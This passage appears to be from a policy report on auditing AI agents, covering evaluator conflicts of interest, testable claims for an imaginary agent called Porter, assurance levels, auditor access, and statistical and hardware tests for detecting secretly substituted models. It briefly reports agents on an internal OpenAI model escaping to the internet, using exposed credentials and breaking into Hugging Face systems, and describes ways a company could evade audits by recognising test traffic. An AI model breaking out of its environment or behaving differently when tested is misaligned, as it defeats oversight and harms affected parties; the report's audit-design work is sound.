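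The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. An audit office for AI agents might likewise get truthful reports but see little change in the agents unless a bad report has consequences for the company.

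### Which parts of the treatment mattered

The researchers introduced the random assignment, the central payment and the repeat checks together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. The fee was also almost double the usual price, so the trial cannot separate the effect of who paid the auditors from the effect of how much they were paid.

Accuracy pay started a year later, so the timing gives some indication of its effect. Reported pollution in the new system had been declining, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonuses began. Something else could have changed then, so this evidence is weaker than a randomised comparison. There is also tentative evidence that repeat checks work by themselves. At plants in the old system, auditors reported more accurately if the colleges had recently checked another of their clients.

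Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and still skip the measurements. Auditors known for leniency would still win clients if checks were introduced without random assignment. They tentatively put the extra cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300. The trial lasted only two years, and they warn that over a longer period the people doing the repeat checks might collude with the auditors.

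### Conflicts of interest among AI evaluators

*AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (The Business Index, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already pay outside evaluators to work inside their companies. This combines the fee problem with the risk of "cultural capture" that Lilian Edwards saw in Dario Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators. An evaluator who shares an office with a company's engineers every day may come to see faults as they do, even if the company doesn't pay the evaluator's salary.

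METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, avoids the fee problem by taking no money from the leading AI companies. It has still faced criticism over its staff's personal ties. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that a lead outside investigator of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials defend such moves, saying that the field has always been small and that people from the leading companies are well placed to judge what models can do.

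Critics have also objected to some evaluators' links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Many of its members think AI could cause human extinction. That belief would more likely lead an evaluator to exaggerate a danger than to hide one, whereas friendship with someone at the company might do the opposite. Rules about fees can't address beliefs, and excluding everyone who worries about AI would rule out many of the people who know how to test it. Having a second team with different views repeat the tests would be more useful.

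Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the White House accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter entry rules, but the objection is sound. One of her examples is an evaluator who helped design the safeguards under review. Sarbanes-Oxley forbids the equivalent in audits of company accounts. Illinois's law at least limits the financial ties between auditor and company.

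### Comparing the remedies

Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms, and cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors. They also call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. The table compares the main options. The costs are rough judgements, except for the Gujarat figures.

| Remedy | Conflict it removes | Likely cost | What it leaves |
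|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | The auditor depends on the company for payment | A levy, someone to run it, and realistic fees (almost double the usual price in Gujarat) | A company that still picks its auditor can pick a lenient one |
| Random assignment | The company can shop for a lenient auditor | Time for each new auditor to learn the product | Bribes and offers of other work |
| Cooling-off periods | The auditor hopes for a job at the company, or has just left one | Fewer qualified people to choose from | Friendships, family ties and shared beliefs |
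| Published contracts | None directly, but outsiders can see a narrow scope or a company's right to edit | Very little money | Every conflict, though now in the open |
| Repeat audits | The auditor expects nobody to notice a careless or false report | A second team for a sample of tests (20% of readings in Gujarat) | Collusion, or a flawed method that both teams share |

Publishing contracts is the obvious first step because it costs little and requires no new institution. Repeat audits probably offer the best value for money, since they can expose errors regardless of cause. A levy on listed companies and brokers funds the PCAOB, which is a partial precedent for pooled fees, though each company still pays its own auditor. The Gujarat trial did not test a levy, because the researchers raised the money themselves.

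Random assignment would be difficult at first, because only a few agents are widely used and hardly any firms are able to examine them. Gujarat, by contrast, had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, all doing much the same work. An audit office could get most of the benefit by appointing the auditor itself and keeping the same one for several years. Duflo and colleagues make a similar suggestion for financial audits, where a new auditor needs time to learn a client's books.

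### Where the comparison fails

Financial auditors work from detailed standards. If a customer pays in December for a service due in March, accounting rules determine which year the income belongs to, and two competent auditors should agree. No comparable rule exists for how often an agent can buy something without approval before the claim "Dots asks before it buys" becomes misleading.

Financial accounts also cover a closed period. A sale made on 3 March has not changed when the auditor examines it the following January. An agent keeps changing, and Brundage and colleagues think parts of an AI audit's conclusion could become misleading within days or weeks.

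One reply is that financial auditing also began without settled standards. Britain first required company audits in 1844, when auditors did not have to be accountants and no rules determined how to value most assets. American auditors did not routinely count stock or confirm debts with customers before 1938, when the drug company McKesson & Robbins was found to have invented about $19 million in stock and customer debts. The profession made these checks standard practice the next year. On this view, audits of agents should begin before good standards exist, because auditors learn what to require by doing audits and seeing some of them fail.

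The history supports that reply on standards, though investors lost a great deal of money while auditors were learning. The history is less useful for a product that keeps changing, since even the earliest auditors were checking a year that had already ended. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI auditor should state the conditions under which a finding holds, and that the finding should lapse automatically when those conditions change.

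## Turning a company's disclosures into claims that can be tested

An auditor can state the conditions under which a finding holds only if the company has made a claim specific enough to test. Companies that sell AI agents publish few such claims, and most disclose little about safety testing.

### What companies publish about their agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded what companies had made public about 30 prominent agents by 31 December 2025. It looked for eight kinds of information about each agent's safety and evaluation, 240 entries in all, and found nothing for 135 of them. It found no results from the company's own safety tests for 25 agents, and nothing about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four agents (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had their own system card, a document that reports a system's safety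 tests and known risks. By contrast, companies had published scores on tests of ability for nine agents.

The index covers only public information, so an empty entry does not prove that a company did no testing. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The index also predates Muse and Dots.

The developers of the underlying models have become less open too, at least on one measure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, though the two averages are not strictly comparable because many of the indicators and some of the companies had changed. Most developers published risk evaluations, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat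 them.

Information about incidents is even patchier. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) covers 13 developers and rates progress on reporting incidents as "moderate" among the leaders and "limited" among the rest. It concludes that the public does not know how common serious incidents are. Security researchers or affected parties had publicly reported incidents or security concerns for eight of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), written by employees of a company that sells agent security products, collects 336 public reports of agent failures. It warns that these reports reflect what people disclose, so an auditor cannot use them to work out how often agents fail.

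### Rewriting a disclosure

Even a specific-sounding disclosure can give an auditor little to test. Staufer and colleagues found that HubSpot reported that its Breeze agents had undergone penetration testing, in which hired specialists try to break into a system, but gave neither the method nor the results. The statement would be true even if the testing was brief and covered only an old version.

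A testable claim needs a subject, a version, conditions, a measure, a threshold, a period and the evidence that would settle it. Suppose a company sells a personal agent called Porter, which has 2 million users. Porter is imaginary, and so are all the figures about it. The company makes five statements:

- Porter asks before every payment.
- It resists planted instructions in at least 99% of cases.
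- The company publishes serious incidents within 15 days.
- It does not train on users' email.
- It deletes data within 30 days of a request.

To test the first statement, the auditor has to decide what counts as a payment. Deposits and new subscriptions should count, since both commit the user's money. The word "asks" could mean either showing the user the payee and amount or relying on a box the user ticked months ago to allow any purchase under $50. Under the rewritten claim, only approval of a particular payee and amount counts.

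The auditor would also specify the versions and period covered, here every version that customers used between 1 January and 30 June 2027. The tests would use the default settings and include shopping pages that falsely state that the user has already agreed. The auditor would measure the share of completed payments that the user had not approved and compare it with a threshold of one in 10,000.

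The other four claims cover the same versions and period.

| The company's statement | Claim an auditor can test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Porter asks before every payment | At default settings, at most one in 10,000 completed payments lacked the user's prior approval of the payee and amount | Test purchases; payment records matched to approvals |
| It resists planted instructions in at least 99% of cases | At default settings, Porter acted on at most 1% of the hostile instructions that the auditor hid in emails, web pages and files | Attacks on test accounts; a repeat of the company's own tests |
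| The company publishes serious incidents within 15 days | Within 15 days of any employee learning of it, the company published every fault that exposed the private data of 100 or more users or wrongly spent over $10,000 | Incident files, customer complaints and staff interviews, compared with published reports |
| It does not train on users' email | No email that Porter read, and no summary or note made from one, entered the training data of any model at the company or its suppliers | Training data and records of its origin |
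| It deletes data within 30 days of a request | In at least 999 of 1,000 requests, the data was gone from live systems, logs, backups and suppliers' systems within 30 days | Requests from test accounts; searches of storage systems |

Porter could resist 99% of planted instructions and still be at risk, because an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100). Real attempts are not independent, because a trick that fails once may keep failing. However, a successful trick may work on thousands of users. The auditor should choose the attacks, because the company could reach 99% by testing Porter against old attacks that its filters already detect.

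*The Agent Incident Registry* compares its records with InjecAgent, an existing set of attack tests, and finds that testing attacks alone misses failures that involve no attacker. For example, Porter could resist every planted instruction and still send a client list to the wrong person.

For incidents, much depends on the definition of "serious". California's frontier AI law also requires critical safety incidents to be reported to the state within 15 days of discovery, but its definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so few of Porter's failures would qualify. The claim also needs to specify the minimum each report must contain, or the company could comply by publishing a single vague line. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which draws on the views of 23 experts, recommends that reports on agents cover autonomy, delegation, memory and interactions with other agents.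 The auditor should also read the complaints, because a company that never investigates them will have few incidents to publish.

The statements about email and deletion depend on what the company counts as email and as deletion. Porter might delete an email that mentions its user is changing jobs but keep a note of the job change. If the company trained a model on that note, it could say it had not trained on email. It could also say it had deleted a file that it had removed from the user's account but kept in a backup for a year.

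### How large a failure matters

If "Porter asks before every payment" is taken literally, a single unapproved payment would make it false, and no number of successful tests could prove that Porter never makes one. An auditor therefore needs a materiality limit, as in financial auditing, but expressed here as a failure rate.

If each of Porter's users makes one payment a month, a rate of one in 10,000 means 200 unapproved payments a month. At $200 each, roughly the average purchase on Muse, they would total $40,000. Most users would never encounter the problem, and a company could afford to refund those who did. A limit of one in 1,000 would allow 2,000 such payments a month, which is hard to reconcile with the word "every". A limit of one in 100,000 would protect users better, but the auditor would need about ten times as many test payments to check it. One in 10,000 is a reasonable compromise,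 though other limits could also be defended.

A rate alone can hide serious failures. One unapproved payment of $20,000 would matter more than a hundred unapproved coffee purchases, and so would a fault that affected only blind users who rely on screen readers. In 1999, the SEC warned financial auditors that a misstatement below the usual 5% guideline could still be material, for example if it turned a loss into a profit or concealed an illegal transaction. For Porter, an auditor should likewise report any payment, however small, that the company deliberately let through without approval.

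The auditor or the audit office should set the limit before testing starts. If Porter's company set it and already knew that one payment in 4,000 went through without approval, it could choose a limit of one in 3,000 so that it would pass. Auditors in Illinois will soon have to make similar judgements. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that each yearly report must address the developer's "substantial compliance or material deviations" from the Act's framework requirements.

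### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors could reach the same conclusion about Porter after very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence a conclusion deserves.

| Level | Duration | Access | What it can detect | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with some filters switched on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
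| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the system's inner workings; samples of logs and training data; incident records; staff interviews | Carelessness; favourable test results picked from a larger set | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
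| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, which reveal later alterations; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

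The levels were designed for audits of whole companies that develop frontier models. Applying them to single claims about one agent is an adaptation, but it is useful because Porter's five claims require different amounts of trust in the company.

AAL-1 is enough for the payment claim. The auditor can buy things through ordinary accounts and see directly whether Porter asks, although testing a limit of one in 10,000 requires many purchases.

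The claim about planted instructions needs AAL-2. An outsider can also attack Porter, but the 99% figure came from the company's own tests. Only an auditor who can repeat those tests and read the logs could tell whether the company had left out bad results. The incident claim also needs AAL-2 because the evidence is in internal files and staff members' memories. Even with that access, the auditor could miss an incident that managers had agreed never to write down.

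AAL-2 also suits the deletion claim. The auditor can ask the company to delete the data in test accounts and then search a sample of its storage systems for any remaining data. The conclusion would apply only to the sampled systems, and the auditor would have to assume that the company had not hidden a copy elsewhere.

Testing the claim about training on email requires AAL-3, because the claim covers every model the company has trained, including any it has not mentioned. AAL-2 cannot detect undisclosed training. Until AAL-3 becomes practical, an auditor could report at most that the training data it sampled contained no email from Porter's users. That would not prove that the company never trains on email.

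None of the five claims seems to justify AAL-4, which Brundage and colleagues envision for uses such as verifying an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

### How much of the company to audit

An auditor could examine only Porter, or the whole company that makes it. Examining only Porter would cost less because it needs fewer specialists, and it could happen more often. It would also stay close to what customers experience. Staufer and colleagues warn that regulators and buyers who rely only on documents about the model risk false assurance. If Porter's company rents its model, most of what sets Porter apart is in the product.

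Brundage and colleagues start with the company as a whole to avoid judging it by one product. A company might offer its best-behaved system for audit while running a riskier one elsewhere, and they call the mistake of overlooking the riskier system "portfolio blindness". The company might also protect its public service well but leave the computers that store its models exposed. A thief who copied a model from those computers could run it without any of the safeguards the auditor had tested.

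Events in 2026 strengthened this argument. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) describes how agents running on an internal OpenAI research model reached the open internet in July, found exposed credentials and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. About 700 agents took part. An audit limited to the agents OpenAI sells would not have covered that model. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that critics say many earlier proposals for governing AI overlooked internal use.

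But a whole-company audit could produce a long report on model security and still not establish whether Porter asks before it buys a train ticket. The simplest solution is to set the scope separately for each claim. To test the payment claim, the auditor needs to examine little beyond the product. The deletion claim also involves the company's backups and suppliers, and the training claim involves every model the company trains. A separate audit of the whole company should cover dangers such as the one at Hugging Face, and the agent's auditor could draw on its findings. If nobody has done that audit, the report on Porter should make clear that its conclusion covers only five claims about one agent, not the company as a whole.

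### Passing by promising little

Suppose a rival of Porter states only that its agent "may ask you to confirm some purchases". The rival would pass an audit even if its agent asked before only one purchase in ten. Porter would fail if it didn't ask before just one purchase in 5,000. Auditing only what companies choose to promise therefore gives them a reason to promise less.

The Illinois law has some of this weakness because its audits check companies against their own frameworks. Its ban on false statements also makes precise promises riskier than vague ones, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes a good-faith exception.

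One remedy is to require every company to answer the same questions. Illinois does this to a limited extent for frontier models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* lists required details such as the languages a model supports, its intended uses and general restrictions on it. The law encourages but does not require companies to match the industry's best practices in their disclosures. A similar list for agents could include the share of payments that go through without specific approval and how long deleted data stays in backups. Porter's rival would then have to publish its poor figure, and an auditor could check it. But a company may disclose a bad figure honestly and keep selling the agent, and customers may never read the figure.

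Outside standards go further because they set a minimum that every agent must meet. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge companies against regulations and industry best practice as well as their own claims, and to choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's. Agreeing on a standard is difficult, however. For deletion, lawmakers could start from European privacy law, which normally gives companies a month to respond to a request. For planted instructions, any fixed pass mark could become meaningless within months as attackers find new methods. A standard written too early might also protect a weak design, since companies would have little reason to exceed the minimum.

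Required disclosures are a better place to start than standards, because a legislature can require companies to report a number before anyone agrees on what it should be. Until it does, an audit office could write "none found" wherever it finds no public information, as Staufer and colleagues do. If the office listed the same five questions for every agent, customers could see which ones Porter's rival had left unanswered. Standards could follow for payments and deletion, where the measures are fairly clear and auditors would soon have figures from several companies to compare.

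## Getting access and confirming that the tested agent is the one in use

An ordinary account is enough to start testing Porter's payment claim, but testing the deletion claim requires access to the company's storage systems. Whatever access the company grants, the auditor also has to confirm that the agent being tested is the one Porter's 2 million users have.

### Six forms of access

The table lists the main forms of access, from the shallowest to the deepest.

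| Form of access | What an auditor can conclude | What it exposes | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public account | How Porter behaved in the tasks tried | Nothing that a customer could not see | None needed |
| Programming interface with settings | How much each filter contributes, and what the agent does without it | A version of Porter with its safeguards off | Named users, a record of every query and an end date |
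| Logs and documents | How often something happened to real users, and whether practice matches policy | Users' messages, trade secrets and known weaknesses | Samples with names removed, read on company premises |
| Staff interviews | Why people made certain decisions, and what nobody wrote down | Trade secrets, and employees who criticise their managers | Confidentiality, and no managers in the room |
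| Model internals | What the model can do when testers look inside it or retrain it | The model itself, which a thief could copy | Isolated computers that the company supplies |
| On-site inspection | Which software the company's machines are running | The layout and security of its data centres | Vetted inspectors with escorts |

Auditors with deeper access still need the shallower kinds. An auditor could study the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, for months without noticing that Porter's app shows the wrong price on its approval screen.

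Brundage and colleagues regard a programming interface with generous usage limits as the minimum access for testing models and systems. They also want auditors to see versions that customers never get, such as a model without its usual safeguards, because these show how much harm could follow if the safeguards failed.

Auditors could protect secrets with a method used in company takeovers. A possible buyer may need to see a competitor's prices, so a "clean team" studies them in a "clean room", a sealed office or computer system. The team stays out of decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict. Porter's auditors could likewise work on monitored company laptops and divide the work so that no one person sees both the filters and the training data. Contracts can also make an audit firm financially liable for leaks.

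The auditor also has to keep its tests secret, because if Porter's engineers saw the planted instructions in advance, they could train the agent to ignore those particular ones. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that hide the company's model from the auditor and the auditor's tests from the company. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a computer that even its owner cannot look into. As of January 2026, these trials had involved only small systems that no customer used.

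Companies can also use secrecy to hide bad results. Amodei said that under his proposal Anthropic could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. But Chiodo told Krywko that a company that starts by reserving a right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety", and Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". An audit office could rule on disputed redactions itself. If a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues would let the auditor count the refusal against it, as financial auditing standards do.

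### How a conclusion goes out of date

Suppose the auditor tests Porter in January 2027 and finds that it acts on 0.8% of planted instructions, within the 1% limit. It also asks before every test payment. The company then makes three changes:

- On 3 March, Porter gains a tool for bank transfers. The approval screen covers card purchases only, because nobody on the team thought of a transfer as a payment.
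- On 10 April, engineers loosen a filter that had been blocking genuine order confirmations. Porter now acts on 0.9% of planted instructions.
- On 2 May, the company routes a tenth of users, chosen at random, to a cheaper model that acts on 5% of them.

The first change makes the payment claim false. After the third change, the overall rate for planted instructions is 1.31% (0.9 × 0.9% + 0.1 × 5%), so the claim about planted instructions is also false, although nine users in ten still have an agent that would pass. An auditor who came back in June with three new accounts would have a 73% chance (0.9^3) of not being given the cheaper model on any of them. Nobody at the company has lied, and each change had an ordinary business reason.

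The first remedy is for the company to give the auditor, with every release, a digitally signed list of Porter's models, standing instructions, tools, filters and routing rules. Software makers already produce similar lists, called software bills of materials, so that buyers can find out whether a product contains a faulty component. The company could keep the instructions secret by listing only their hash, a short code that is computed from the text and changes if anyone alters a single letter. The signature would prove that the list came from the company and that nobody had changed it since, but the auditor would still have to compare the list with the running service to check that it was true.

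The company should also tell the auditor about important changes before making them. If it had told the auditor about the bank transfer tool in February, a few test transfers would have exposed the gap before any customer found it. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors should not overreact to small changes.

Unreported changes are a reason for audit conclusions to expire. Brundage and colleagues propose that certificates lapse automatically, with each certificate naming the model version, safety settings and form of deployment it depends on. Similarly, in aviation, an approved organisation must apply to amend its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. For AI, there is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new review. A fixed end date, perhaps six months after the test, would be a useful backstop.

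Re-testing everything after each release would be far too expensive. Brundage and colleagues' lowest estimate for a limited audit is $300,000, and at that price weekly audits would cost $15.6 million a year. They suggest matching the frequency of checks to the speed of change, with automated monitoring of the agent's behaviour, a review after events such as a new model or a serious incident, and a yearly or half-yearly review of things that change more slowly, such as management. The auditor can also limit each re-test to the claims that a change affects. For example, the bank transfer tool means the payment claim must be tested again, but it has little bearing on whether the company trains models on email.

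### Recognising a model by its answers

Routing is the hardest of Porter's three changes to detect from outside, because the app looks the same whichever model answers. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that models could often name their family and developer, but gave correct technical details, such as their size, less than 5% of the time. They also found that a hidden instruction could usually make a model claim another identity.

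*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced a statistical test that compares answers from the public service with answers from a trusted copy of the model. The auditor sends the same prompts to both. A model picks its words partly at random, so two sets of answers will differ even if the same model wrote both. The test therefore measures whether answers differ more between the two sets than within each set. It compares answers in pairs and counts the positions where both have the same token (a word or part of a word).

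Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking for a continuation of a Wikipedia passage, and collected an average of 10 answers per prompt from each of the two models being compared. With the false alarm rate set at 5%, the test's median detection rate was 77.4% for models compressed to save money or altered to add a hidden watermark. It nearly always detected a swap to a different model, although the rate fell to about 75% for some pairs within Meta's Llama family. In the summer of 2024, the researchers checked 31 commercial services offering Llama models, at a cost of less than $1 per service, and found that 11 gave different answers from Meta's published version.

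A company that wanted to cheat could make the test much weaker. Cai and colleagues point out that it could divert only some requests to another model, or recognise an auditor's prompts and send only those to the genuine one. A compressed copy of the model can also be hard to detect. When they trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its compressed copy, the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

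A useful test also has to ignore the adjustments that honest companies make to settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are. With 80 queries, the method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged a complete change of model 78% of the time and a small change of temperature 8% of the time.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, tackle both partial substitution and honest variation. The auditor runs the advertised model privately and calculates how surprising each answer from the public service would be if that model had written it. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, and each answer gets a score:

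z = (observed surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

The auditor then adjusts the assumed temperature until the scores for the whole batch centre on zero. This cancels out most honest differences in settings, which shift all the answers together, while answers from another model still stand out. The test flags the service if too many answers score above 3. Mei and colleagues set the cut-off by simulating 16 to 19 honest configurations. It was between five and eight such answers out of 200, depending on the model and the type of request.

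The test was tried on 26 ordinary services that ran the open model they offered, either Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. The highest false alarm rate for any service was 6.9%. The table gives the detection rates when some of the short answers secretly came from a smaller Gemma model.

| Share of requests diverted | 100 requests | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 29% | 51% |
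| 10% | 56% | 89% | 100% |
| 25% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in usage charges, plus a few minutes on a graphics chip. But when the answers were long, the test caught one substitute, the previous release of Qwen as served by its own developer, at most 7% of the time, even with a quarter of requests diverted. Mei and colleagues, who work with a company called TokenRhythm Technologies, report that their method beat two older ones, Gao and colleagues' test and the one in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). With 200 requests, neither older test caught any substitution when 10% of requests were diverted. Mei and colleagues adapted the older tests themselves, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

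### Applying these tests to an agent

An agent is harder to check than the services in these experiments for three reasons. First, the auditor needs a copy of the model, and only OpenAI and Meta hold the weights behind Dots and Muse. Gao and colleagues' test can also compare a service with its own earlier answers, which avoids this problem. While auditing Porter, the auditor could collect a few hundred answers from the model being tested and later compare the public service's answers with them.

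Standing instructions can also cause false alarms. One service in Mei and colleagues' study adds its own instructions to every request, and their test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, although it was not one of the substitutes. Every agent has such instructions, so the auditor would need to use the same ones when collecting the comparison answers. If the company later rewrote them, the test might flag the agent even though the model was the same. It would still be useful to know that the instructions had changed, but the result would not be evidence that the company had substituted another model.

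Finally, an agent produces much less text for an auditor to examine. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, note that many services discard the model's text when it calls a tool and reveal only the action. Their method identifies a model by its pattern of tool choices, and they found that the surrounding instructions had little effect on this pattern. This method seems to suit Porter better, although the auditor would have to offer the same tools in each comparison. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that outsiders usually have to work through a fixed user interface, without control over the model's settings or access to the logs. A programming interface would make all of these tests easier.

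If an audit office ran a weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate, it would get two or three false alarms a year for each honest company. An alarm should therefore lead to a repeat test and a question to the company before anyone publishes an accusation.

### Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

Two other methods could give direct evidence of which model ran, but only if the company builds them into its service.

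The first uses secure enclaves. When the software starts, the chip computes a hash of what it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. The auditor checks that this hash matches the one recorded during the audit. The company can keep its software secret, but the auditor has to trust the manufacturer.

The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation was done correctly but does not reveal the data behind it. The company would commit to one set of weights, then attach to each answer a proof that those weights produced it. The auditor would not have to trust a chip, but the proof has to cover the whole calculation, and a model with 27 billion weights may do roughly 27 billion multiplications per token. Cai and colleagues judged in 2025 that such proofs added substantial overhead for large models. They found that secure hardware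 slowed models down less but required particular equipment.

The cost for a service as large as Muse is uncertain because OpenMined's trials used only small systems. For now, hardware looks more practical for everyday use. Proofs might be affordable for a small random sample of answers, as long as the company could not predict which ones the auditor would choose.

Both methods would establish more about Porter's model than about the agent as a whole. Standing instructions reach the model as part of its input, so the company could rewrite them without changing the model's hash. It could include the instructions in the hash or the proof, but tools are harder to cover. A shop's website and a bank's transfer service run on other companies' computers, and no proof about the model would show that Porter's app displayed the right price before the user pressed "approve". Even with the genuine model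 in one enclave, the company could serve users a cheaper one from elsewhere, unless their apps rejected every answer without a valid signature.

### The Huawei centre

British officials spent years on a similar problem with telecoms equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 to look for security weaknesses in the equipment before and during its use in UK networks. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers. They worked in a building that the government considered secure and Huawei had approved to hold all its source code.

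An oversight board supervised the centre from 2014. Its chair was the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and its deputy chair was a Huawei executive. EY checked every year that the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters.

With this very deep access, 38 staff completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to phone companies. But they could not show that the code they had read was the code used in the network. A build process turns source code into software a machine can run. The centre tried to repeat that process and compare the result with the version Huawei had released.

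Huawei's build process was too disorderly for this to work. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) described build computers that still contained leftovers from earlier jobs, tools that could produce different software from the same code, and components that differed despite having the same version number. The centre had managed a repeatable build for one broadband product, but no UK phone company could install that version because it didn't work with their other software. The board could give only "limited assurance" about the equipment. The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused them.

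A year later, the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) reported that the centre had matched eight product builds. But each match was still a special project, and the NCSC doubted that Huawei could keep it up. The centre also had to examine five versions of one 5G base station because the UK's four network operators did not all use the same software. The board's *Annual Report 2021* again recorded eight builds and described progress as in line with expectations. Huawei had also promised to make matching possible for all official releases of its network products sold in the UK from December 2020. A match proves only that the inspectors read the right code, and the same report found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software.

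By then, American sanctions had led the NCSC to advise phone companies to stop buying some Huawei products. The government later closed the oversight committee and replaced it with "stronger departmental governance arrangements", according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

### Agents that change every week

After about nine years of work, the centre had matched eight builds. An agent updated weekly has 52 releases a year, and several versions may be in use at once. With three models and four filter settings, Porter could have 12 versions in use at once.

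The installed software would also be harder to obtain. British phone companies had Huawei's software on their own equipment, so inspectors could compare it with the source code. Porter's customers have only the app. The rest of the software runs on the company's servers, so the auditor would need secure hardware or an on-site inspection to find out what is installed there.

In other ways, an agent is easier to check, because one company controls all the servers and can update them together. The NCSC also regarded a reliable link between source code and installed software as a normal by-product of good engineering, so a well-run AI company may already have one. An audit office could require this link before starting an audit, and test it by picking a past release at random and asking the company to rebuild it. If the company could not rebuild it, the auditor could still report how Porter behaved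 on the days of the tests, but should not extend the conclusion to other versions.

How long an audit finding stays valid also depends on how the company designs its agent. Suppose all of Porter's payments pass through a small, separate program that blocks any transaction the user has not approved, and the company changes that program only twice a year. An auditor could examine the program thoroughly and use secure hardware to confirm that it was still running. The conclusion about payments could then remain valid even if the model changed every week, as long as no new tool bypassed the program. Resistance to planted instructions depends much more on the model and its filters, so the auditor would have to retest it whenever either changed.

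## Testing the live agent without the company knowing

A company that knows when an auditor will test its agent can prepare. Porter's engineers might tighten the filters for a week, or route the auditor's accounts to their most careful model. Shadow testing, which runs alongside the live service, makes such preparation harder. The auditor can open covert accounts and use them as a customer would, or send copies of live requests to a second instance of the agent whose actions have no effect. The auditor can also repeat an announced test in secret and compare the results.

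### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that could recognise an official emissions test and cut emissions during the test, as Transport & Environment's *VW caught cheating emissions tests by US regulators after ICCT tip-off* describes. Official tests were easy to recognise because they took place in a laboratory, with the car on rollers. Arvind Thiruvengadam, one of the researchers who tested the cars, had not analysed the software, but he told Autoblog (2015) that there were many ways to recognise a test, such as using a sensor to detect an open bonnet.

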